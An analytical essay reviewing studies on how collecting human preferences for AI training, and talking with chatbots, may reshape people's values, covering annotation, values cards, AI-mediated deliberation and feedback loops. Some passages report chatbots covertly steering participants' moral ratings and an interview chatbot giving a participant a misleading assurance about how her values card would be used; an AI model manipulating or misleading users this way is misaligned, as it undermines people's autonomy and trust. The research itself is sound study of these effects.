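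That fits the earlier paper *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, according to which people who are more inclined to question their first answer accept more low offers. It also fits Kool's remark in the university's story that participants "could just be taking the easy way out". On this reading, the training instructions brought out a dislike of unfairness that people already had. But this assumes that people who think carefully are thinking about money. A participant could think hard, decide that nobody should teach an AI to accept unfair treatment, and refuse for that reason. Her choices would look the same as if she had acted on instinct, and the university's story says that the researchers did not ask people about their motives.

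*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) suggests that what people understand about the training affects how they play. In the first of two experiments, some participants could choose whether to let their responses train an AI for future players, and whether to read about how it would use them. Most agreed to the training and did not read the explanation. They played like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the explanation refused more unfair offers. Because people chose whether to read it, the readers may have been more conscientious or more concerned about fairness to begin with. In the second experiment, a long explanation had about the same effect as a short one.

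If knowing about the training were enough to change people's behaviour, those who agreed without reading should have changed too. This is evidence against the idea that participants were reacting to being watched, and some evidence that they were thinking about what the AI would learn. It therefore seems most likely that behaviour changed in the first session because the game came to mean something different to people. Habit and a lasting change of meaning explain the second session's results about equally well. How much people care about fairness may also have changed, but the results can be explained without this.

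The same finding suggests that the effect is larger in annotators than in ordinary users. Annotators have to read guidelines to do their job, while chatbot users who have clicked "agree" on a consent form have probably not thought about what their messages teach the model.

Treiman and colleagues see the change in behaviour as a problem for developers who want an unbiased record of what people prefer. Treiman gives the example of drivers who drive more carefully than usual because they know their driving will train a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only from perfect driving might be more dangerous. Chatbot developers, though, may care more about how people think an AI should behave than about how they behave themselves. Someone who is often impatient may sincerely want a patient assistant. The record is misleading only if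 the developer treats it as a description of how that person behaves.

People won't always use this influence to teach fairness. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours of its launch.

### Making people's answers fit the algorithm

In Treiman's experiments, the change was a side effect of telling people about the training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change people's answers to match the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes. They worked mainly with two such models, which differ in how they judge a stretch of play in the driving game.

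The partial return model assumes that people prefer the stretch that earns more points. The regret model assumes that they prefer the stretch with better decisions. It measures regret as the number of points that the decisions cost compared with the best possible play:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best total from the start} - (\text{points earned} + \text{best total from where the stretch ends})$$

This version of their example uses invented numbers and the game's usual scoring (−1 for a move, +1 for a coin, +50 for the goal). The vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44, which it gets by driving straight there. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. Path B goes three moves towards the goal and picks up none.

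| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned in three moves | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves left to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Best total from there | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

Path A has earned two more points, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose it about 88% of the time. Path B's regret is four points lower, so the regret model predicts that people will choose A only about 2% of the time. If the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer that a person who picks B dislikes coins or enjoys losing points.

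Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices fit one model or the other more closely. First, they displayed the partial return or regret next to each path, without telling people to use the number. Developers could not normally do this, because they would already need to know the person's values. Second, they taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it. Third, they changed only the question. A comparison group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

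They then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using the same kind of penalty that engineers use to fit a reward model.

| Intervention | People in each group | Answers under the partial return model | Answers under the regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | Fitted better | Fitted better |
| Training people | 10 | Fitted better | Fitted better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Fitted better | No better |
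| Rewording the question | 9 | Fitted slightly better | No clear difference |

In the test with a different game, people learned the method with the delivery vehicle and then judged a spaceship's paths under a new points system. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well, and better than the partial return group's choices fitted partial return even after training. Training in partial return therefore moved people away from how they would naturally judge.

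Rewording the question had unpredictable results. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending to favour a third model, in which preferences depend on how well things turned out, including luck. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model instead. The groups had only nine or ten people each, so such results are tentative, but they suggest that even a neutral-looking question can influence the answer.

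None of this shows that anyone's values changed, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not intend to change them. They taught every participant the points system beforehand, which let them calculate what each model predicted. So the values in the experiment were the researchers' own. Participants had no prior attachment to coins that could have shifted, and the researchers didn't measure what participants cared about outside the game.

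The spaceship result is the closest the experiment comes to a test in a new setting. People who had learned to judge by immediate points kept doing so when the vehicle, map and points were all different, but they may have thought they were still supposed to. In the training experiments, the researchers also reworded the question to suit the method each group had learned, so part of the effect could come from the wording.

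Developers have no points system to check a real annotator's answers against. Suppose a company teaches annotators to judge an AI agent's work by the quality of its decisions at each step, and the annotators' choices become easier to predict. The company cannot tell from this whether annotators are expressing their values more clearly, following instructions, or starting to care about different things. Even in the game, training people in partial return made their answers fit the assumed model more closely, but the points systems that the algorithm learned from those answers led to comparatively poor play.

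### Answers with no settled preference behind them

All these experiments assume that people have a preference that training or wording could distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have none. They sort responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference forms only while the annotator is answering.
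- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who did not read the text.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under different wordings, and fits with the person's other attitudes and choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these types in two collections of human ratings. In one of them, PRISM, people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale, and some scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West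 is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The researchers examined only cases in which people had contradicted themselves, so these proportions do not describe annotation in general. They also classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, without asking the annotators. An annotator might have good reason to score the same greeting differently when comparing it with different replies.

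In the other collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one person gave a rating of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

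The effect of wording on the average rating also varied. The reactor requests averaged 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, whereas two questions about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3. This difference matters for training. If annotators with no view choose at random, half will pick each answer, and the usual preference model will score the two answers equally, so the reward model learns no preference between them. If a technical phrase leads 73% of them to pick the same answer, that answer scores one point higher, just as it would if 73% had a firm conviction. Collecting more ratings averages out the random choices but makes the preference caused by the wording look more certain.

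The more consistent half of annotators also gave the requests harmfulness ratings about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They say the risk is greatest when only a few people rate each prompt, as is typical in RLHF.

The stricter verdicts are not necessarily the true ones. An annotator who gives every request at least 90 can never contradict herself by 15 points, so strict raters will tend to look consistent whether or not they have thought carefully. Someone who uses the whole scale has many more chances to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. A developer who removed them would make the remaining ratings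 stricter overall, and might believe she was only removing errors.

### What follows if there was no value to distort

Recording an annotator's answer about a greeting cannot distort her view if she has none. Some apparent reflexive effects may therefore not be real. If researchers had asked the annotator about the Kanye West answer before and after a month of work, they might have taken the 33-point fall as a sign that the job had changed her standards. Treiman's experiments avoid this problem because random answering would have been equally common in the comparison group. Any study that follows annotators over time would need a comparison group for the same reason.

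But people who have no preference may also adopt the one that was recorded. Suppose annotators split at random over whether a neutral answer about a celebrity is balanced or evasive, and a slight effect of wording tips the total towards "balanced". The company trains a model on the result, and the model then always gives neutral answers. An annotator who had no view now sees neutral answers repeatedly and, unlike the British doctors who kept prescribing heart drugs after the payments stopped, has no standard of her own to judge them by. She may come to think that a good answer about a celebrity is a neutral one. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly describe human values as a moving target, "partially formed by the asking", though their data do not show anyone adopting a recorded answer as a standard.

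Their tests for a genuine preference could not detect this if it happened. An annotator who had fully absorbed the company's guidelines would answer consistently across days, wordings and related questions. She would pass the tests, and her preferences would by then be genuine. The tests show whether a preference is settled, but not where it came from. Finding that out would require asking her before she had read the guidelines.

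Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Consistency checks will not reveal this disagreement, because each annotator can be perfectly consistent. The usual remedy is to define the word in the guidelines and train everyone to use it in the same way. This gives the reward model clearer data, but it also replaces three people's ideas of helpfulness with one, at least while they are annotating.

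### From six minutes to a working day

Treiman's participants played for about six minutes, and most of Hatgis-Kessell's judged 35 to 50 pairs of paths. Professional annotators may do the same kind of work for months, and so may content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's written rules. Multiplying the short-term effects by the length of the job would be a mistake, because several other things change as the job gets longer.

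Participants in the ultimatum game could decide what to teach the AI, and they chose fairness. Annotators have guidelines that settle much of this for them, and they may lose work if they ignore them. Their answers are therefore weaker evidence of what they want, but they also get more practice in judging by someone else's standard. Over time they may become more attached to that standard, or grow bored and apply it mechanically, as the British doctors seem to have ticked their boxes. Their experiences outside work can also correct what they learn there. An annotator who has learned to prefer cautious medical answers has a reason to reconsider if a friend complains about a chatbot that would only tell him to see a doctor.

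A useful study would test annotators before they saw their guidelines, asking them to judge some AI answers and to do something the guidelines do not cover, such as advising a friend or choosing between two doctors. Researchers would repeat both tasks after several months and again after the annotators had left the job, and compare the results with those of people who did equally repetitive work, such as transcribing recordings. If only the annotators' judgments of AI answers changed, they probably learned a skill rather than changed their values.

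The researchers would have to track everyone who left early. A company that drops annotators for disagreeing too often will end up with annotators whose answers fit its guidelines better each year, even if nobody has changed their mind.

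## Methods that ask people to reflect before their values are recorded

If some annotators have no settled view of what they are judging, a developer could help them form one before recording it. Several projects try to do this by having a chatbot interview people about their values. An interview may help a person put into words something she already cared about, but it may also give her a new idea that she mistakes for her own.

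### A dialogue about respect

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested a system that builds a separate reward model for each person. Their main example is a game in which computer-controlled agents move around a small grid of orchards, finding apples and rubbish. Each agent owns one orchard. The participant decides what it means for one agent, the blue one, to behave respectfully.

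1. An algorithm sorts recordings of the game into groups of similar behaviour and picks a typical one from each group.
2. The participant says whether the blue agent is respectful in each recording and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is judging by and suggests others. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, have it guess that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It adds that she could also consider whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples.
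4. She replies to the guess and the suggestions. If she has changed her mind, she can go back and explain the recordings again.
5. The model predicts her verdict on new recordings and asks her about the one it is least sure of.

For the last step, the system calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities it gives to the two possible verdicts:

$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

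Probabilities of 55% and 45% give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 95% and 5% give 0.1. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and labels new behaviour as respectful or disrespectful.

Twenty-one people from the University of Waterloo talked to the system for about 16 minutes and then labelled 50 recordings. Their reward models scored 68% on average, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's own labels scored 79% in that study, but only 59% in the first, which was about respect. People's ideas of respect varied a lot. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

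People labelled the 50 recordings after the dialogue, so better predictions don't show that the dialogue uncovered a definition they already had. Suppose the suggestion about rubbish persuades someone to mark down agents that leave it lying around. Only a model given the conversation can predict this, so the dialogue improves predictions even though it changed the person's definition.

Interviews afterwards suggest that the dialogue changed some participants' definitions. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" these definitions, and seven of the 21 participants went back to explain the first recordings again. The researchers count this as a success for reflection, and it may be one, since a person can care about respect as much as before and understand better what it requires in an orchard. But the researchers did not test for the reflexive effect. Apart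 from the interviews, they did not compare what participants valued before and after the dialogue, and they did not ask again later.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) wanted one shared target for training instead of a reward model for each person. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, as long as paying attention to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second consideration expresses a value.

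The 500 participants were Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked what ChatGPT should take into account. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked for a personal story, or for a role model and what that role model would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. If someone else had already produced a very similar card, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it represented them.

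In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, a parent who had focused on discipline realises that curiosity does more for a child's growth and sense of achievement. Participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

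To find the winning values, they used PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, which also counts indirect support. If some people judge curiosity wiser than discipline and others judge a third value wiser than curiosity, the third value gains from both judgments. On the abortion question, this method raised the rank of the value that women with relevant experience most often expressed, whereas a simple vote count lowered it slightly.

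Participants liked the process, which typically took 15 minutes. About 89% felt that it represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the study, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. But people who feel clearer may have discovered what they thought, or may only have learned to express it fluently. An appendix to the paper also treats the 89% who accepted their value's position as having endorsed the winning value over their own, although people can accept a result as fair without agreeing with it.

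The researchers did not measure participants' values before the interview or some weeks after it, so the reflexive effect is untested here too. The stories are the most likely source of such an effect, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by writing an equally good story for the opposite change, in which a parent learns that curiosity leads nowhere without discipline, and giving each participant one of the two at random. The arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill if most people approved of whichever story they read.

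An interview that the paper prints in full shows a different problem, which is that the method can record a person's values incorrectly. A woman began by calling abortion murder, and the chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, which was misleading because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to train one model for everybody. She said no. When the chatbot asked her to think only about her own conversations, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". Her view seems not to have changed during the interview, but the card in the paper omits her condition and so misstates her view.

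### Opinions before and after a mediated discussion

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) did measure political opinions before and after deliberation, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to one another directly. Each person wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted 16 statements that might express the group's common ground, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predictions as votes and returned the winning statement. Participants ranked several such winners and wrote criticisms of the top one. The system then used the criticisms to produce revised statements.

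People rated their positions before the session and immediately after. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, average agreement rose by 9, 9 and 6 points. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side raises the score by 40 points, so a rise of 8 points, the mean of the three, is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

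In another 75 groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change, so hearing other views was not enough to bring people together. The AI may not have been essential either, since participants converged similarly in discussions where they preferred a human mediator's statement.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Participants met in groups, which all discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions.

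| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers tested whether the system had influenced people by checking whether groups' views shifted more when its statements favoured one side. They found no significant link, although the estimate was in the direction of one and the test could have missed a modest influence. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the system, so the shifts might have come from spending an hour thinking about each week's topics.

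People can change their opinions on policy without changing their values. A woman may decide that Britain should jail fewer people because someone in her group argued that prison makes reoffending more likely, and still care about safety as much as before. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the convergence as a sign of belief change, which seems right. The study reports no follow-up measurement, so it doesn't show whether people still held their new opinions a month later.

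Critics have mostly objected to the aim of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus, and that a system optimised for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own conclusions. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair summary without sharing every view in it. This is a better defence of the statements than an explanation of why the ratings converged.

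In a newer experiment, reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money among charities. Facilitation by a language model did not significantly increase consensus, perhaps because the groups already agreed so much without it. Participants strongly preferred having the facilitation, but it changed how much some charities received, an effect the paper calls "algorithmic steering".

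### Richer formats and a stronger pull

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a general case for formats like the values card. Their team includes all three creators of the moral graph, which is the paper's main worked example. They object that choices and ratings mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or is giving in to other people's expectations. Choices also leave out reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste.

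Written principles can include reasons and still leave open how the principles should be applied. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model instructed to be helpful might supply them, refuse, or explain only the concepts. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without deciding which values people should hold. A thick model might exclude anything that is only a means to an end. It might also accept a new value as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, which would help to separate moral growth from drift. They describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far.

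However, even a richer format shapes what people record. A values card requires a list of things to attend to, so a woman who tells the truth out of habit, without attending to anything, has to come up with some. The card's underlying definition also implies that "follow the Bible" is a rule rather than a value, and the woman in the abortion interview might disagree.

People may also be more inclined to adopt a rich description of their values than a crude one. Few people would see a rating of 73 out of 100 as a description of who they are, but they might see a well-written values card that way. The doctor in the earlier illustration lost 4% of her concern for tact each round because the form missed 40% of it and pulled her a tenth of the way towards its version. If a better form missed only 20% but pulled her three-tenths of the way, she would lose 6% each round. Halving the error reduces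 the loss only if the pull less than doubles, and we don't know the size of the error or the pull for values cards. The interview studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current model would probably write more convincing suggestions and stories.

Edelman and colleagues raise a similar worry about free text. They write that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a user would have said unprompted from what the model suggested and the user accepted. But a values card also comes out of a conversation with an AI system, and restricting the form of the answer does not show whether the user or the system thought of it. Edelman and colleagues list the difference between real moral assistance and subtle manipulation among their open questions.

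The best argument for richer formats may be that people can contest what is recorded about them. The woman in the abortion interview could say exactly what was wrong with her card. An annotator who clicks on the longer of two answers never finds out that her choice helped train the reward model to favor length, so she can't correct it if she chose the answer for another reason.

### Telling clarification from steering

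Suppose a participant leaves the orchard game saying that respect includes picking up rubbish. Researchers could test whether the dialogue clarified her view or steered it by asking some weeks later whether she still endorses that view. This would detect short-lived effects, like the effect of analysing reasons on people's choice of poster, but not steering that had worked completely. Bob the believer, for example, would endorse his conspiracy theories. Her endorsement would be stronger evidence that the dialogue had clarified her view if the researchers first showed her the original answers and the suggestions that came before the change, although she would still be judging them by her current values.

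Researchers could also check whether different interviewers get the same result. If an interview only uncovers what a person already values, it should make little difference which company's model conducts it, or whether a human does. But the first conversation may change the person, which makes a second interview hard to compare with it. Assigning different people to each interviewer avoids that problem but compares only averages, which can match even when individuals have moved in opposite directions. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so several of them might steer people the same way and get matching results. Different results wouldn't prove that an interviewer steered anyone, because a person with no settled view may give two interviewers different answers without being steered.

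Freedom to revise the record is closest to Ammann's standard for legitimate value change, which depends on how far a person could have stopped or redirected the change. Both interview methods offer some of this freedom. Participants in one could edit their values cards, and those in the orchard study could return to their first explanations. But people often accept what is on the screen, especially near the end of a paid task. Steering can also cause a revision, and it may have done so for some of the seven orchard participants who returned to their first explanations. Being able to object also helps little if the interviewer treats an objection as a misunderstanding and asks again.

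Choosing the suggestions at random would make steering easier to detect. In the orchard game, the system could suggest rubbish to some participants and stolen apples to others, and make no suggestion to the rest. Before the dialogue, everyone would write down what respect meant to them. They would then judge new recordings straight after it and again three months later. If those who had heard about rubbish still cared more about it three months later than those who had heard about apples, the difference would have come from the suggestion, because chance decided who heard which. Some participants might welcome the idea, but the developer could not call the result a record of values they already held.

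## Effects of trained systems on the values of their users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and her priorities change after the conversation. She may have absorbed values that the chatbot's developer recorded, for example if its answers gave career success more weight than she did. She may also have been persuaded as she would be by any articulate adviser who spent ten minutes on her problem. Such persuasion doesn't require a record of anyone's values, so it would not be a reflexive effect.

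### Conversations that recommended nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot changes people's priorities when it isn't meant to. They gave 200 US adults three dilemmas posted on Reddit. In one, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values, rating from 1 to 6 how much various descriptions of people sounded like them. Their score for personal focus was their average rating on seven items about their own interests, such as independence and success, minus their average on ten items about other people and social order.

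Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words, compiled from the output of the same three models and shown under the same "AI assistant" label. The text restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

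After the second dilemma, personal focus had risen more in the chat groups than in the reading group. The difference was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 times the typical spread between people. Most of the change came from items about achievement and power, while ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third questionnaire, the differences from the reading group were close to zero. About a third of this narrowing came from the reading group, whose personal focus rose gradually throughout the session. All four groups ended the session somewhat more focused on personal interests than they began, perhaps because they had spent half an hour on such dilemmas.

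The reading group also read a dilemma, wrote advice, answered questions about values and saw AI-written text, so none of these can explain the temporary difference. But chatting took about four minutes longer than reading, and it made participants put their thoughts into words. A live chatbot could also raise points that the fixed text left out. No group talked to a person under the same instructions, so the experiment cannot show that the conversation partner had to be an AI.

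Rahman and colleagues think the models' own leanings are the most likely explanation for the shift. Audits have found that commercial models tend to express values typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, where people give more weight to autonomy and achievement. Models could have picked up this leaning from annotators or from the web text they were trained on earlier. Participants' advice echoed the words and ideas of their chatbot, but the amount of echoing did not explain the size of the shift in their values. The three companies' chatbots had similar effects, even though the companies write different specifications. This is weak evidence that the specifications made no difference, because the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between chatbots smaller than about 0.37 points, which is nearly as large as the shift itself.

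By the simplest test, a shift that fades by the next task is not a change in values. It could still matter to someone who accepts a job five minutes after closing the chat. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift affected their advice. Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict who shifted, which suggests that users would be poor judges of whether they had shifted.

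### Conversations meant to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer effect from chatbots instructed to change people's minds. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of eight events from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and had a five-minute chat with a chatbot after each rating. For four of the events, the chatbot, without saying so, tried to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Forty-seven of the participants rated the events again two weeks later.

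| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter judgment (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| A more lenient judgment (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None, unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate effect looks real, but the two-week effect is less certain. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something a second time. The last row of the table doesn't show this movement because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore separated the unrelated-chat events by their first rating. The high ratings stayed about the same during the session but fell significantly over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. The researchers take this as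 a sign that persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings also narrowed, so some of the change in the table would have happened without persuasion.

The paper's title refers to moral values, but the experiment measured verdicts on particular events. A participant could decide that the manager's behaviour was less serious than she had thought, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned pressure from his family, and still care about fairness as much as before. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved did not change consistently. The follow-up used the same eight events, so it could not show whether participants judged new cases differently.

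The effects in the two experiments may have lasted for different lengths of time partly because the chatbots had different instructions. A chatbot that argues for a stricter view of nepotism gives the user a reason she can remember and use when she meets the same case again. A conversation about what to consider may only bring ambition to mind until the next dilemma brings up something else, as happens with constructed preferences. Directed exercises can have lasting effects even without AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise from 2014 whose effect on people's reported values was still detectable four weeks later.

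However, the experiments also measured different things. Teng's participants could repeat an answer they remembered giving, whereas Rahman's faced a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time. If Rahman and colleagues had asked people about the 18-year-old again after two weeks, they might have found that the effect of the advice had lasted even though the shift in priorities had not. An experiment that changed only the chatbot's instructions, with the same questions and follow-up, could show how much the instructions matter.

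### Separating recorded values from persuasion

Teng's experiment can partly separate the two causes. The same model pushed people in either direction according to a rule written by the researchers, so the values it had learned in training cannot explain the direction of the change. The experiment demonstrates persuasion. Rahman and colleagues also describe experiments with writing assistants that researchers had set to favour one side of a debate. Writers' attitudes moved towards that side, and they moved further with an interactive assistant than with the same suggestions shown as static text. An assistant's bias can therefore influence its users' attitudes, although in these cases the bias came from the experimenters and not from annotators or a constitution.

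Rahman's own experiment is closer to normal use because nobody told the chatbots which view to favor. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the shift came from the models' values or from talking a problem through.

A developer could separate the causes by training two versions of one model on constitutions that differed in one respect, such as how much to favour frankness over comfort, and randomly assigning users to them. If one group came to care more about frankness than the other, the constitution would be responsible. If both groups changed in the same way while people who used neither version did not, the cause could be ordinary persuasion or something both versions had learned from the same text. It would also be useful to compare both groups with people who discussed their problems with a human adviser. None of the studies described here used this design.

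### What ChatGPT users wrote about after each update

Developers train new models partly on data from people who have used the old ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop entrenches users' existing beliefs and makes their ideas less diverse. In their formal model, the loop locks in false beliefs once people and the system trust each other enough. They also searched real conversations for signs of lock-in.

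Their data came from WildChat, a collection of chats from a website that gave people access to ChatGPT and recorded what they wrote. It covers about a year, 167,062 users and 837,989 conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used a language model to extract concepts from the chats and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. They then measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were:

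$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\left(\text{average of } N/n\right)}{\log N}$$

*N* is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and *n* is the number in the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from the messages. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares only the root, *N*/*n* is 1 and the diversity score *D* is 1. If the smallest branch containing each pair has a thousand concepts, *N*/*n* is 1,000 and *D* is 0.5.

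Qiu and colleagues focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion. They looked for sudden changes in the trend in diversity on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, though, diversity on these subjects fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that users may have learned to do more with the models, or used each one for different kinds of work.

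The change in trend might also reflect who was using the site. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat is not representative of ChatGPT users and has an unusually large share of power users. A few prolific users finishing a project around the time of an update could have changed the overall result. Qiu and colleagues tried to rule this out by following the most active 1% of users and comparing each person's messages before and after updates. Diversity was lower after updates on all six versions of their measure, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

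Diversity could really fall without a loop. A new version that refused more political questions would immediately narrow the range of topics people wrote about, even if nobody's values had passed through the training data. The new version might also differ from the old one in skill, length and tone as well as values, so researchers cannot use the data to separate the effect of recorded values from the effects of the update's other changes. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the falls occurred, and they call for randomised trials.

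The measure also tracks what people write about, which is only loosely related to their values. A teacher who asks for arguments on both sides of the abortion debate makes the messages more diverse without holding both views. A user who stops asking about religion may be just as devout as before.

### When a loop through users would matter

Developers already have ways to keep AI-written text out of their training data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) argues that these would not break a feedback loop that runs through people, because models can influence human behaviour before anyone records it. An annotator might write every word herself but rely on a view of good advice that she picked up from a chatbot at home, and her answers would pass any filter for synthetic text.

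They define delegation as taking an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Asking for background information need not count. Whether delegation makes people's decisions more alike would depend on several things that researchers can measure:

- how few companies provide the models, and how similar their answers are
- how much the models adapt to each user, and how varied the users' questions are
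- how often people accept the advice and then act on it

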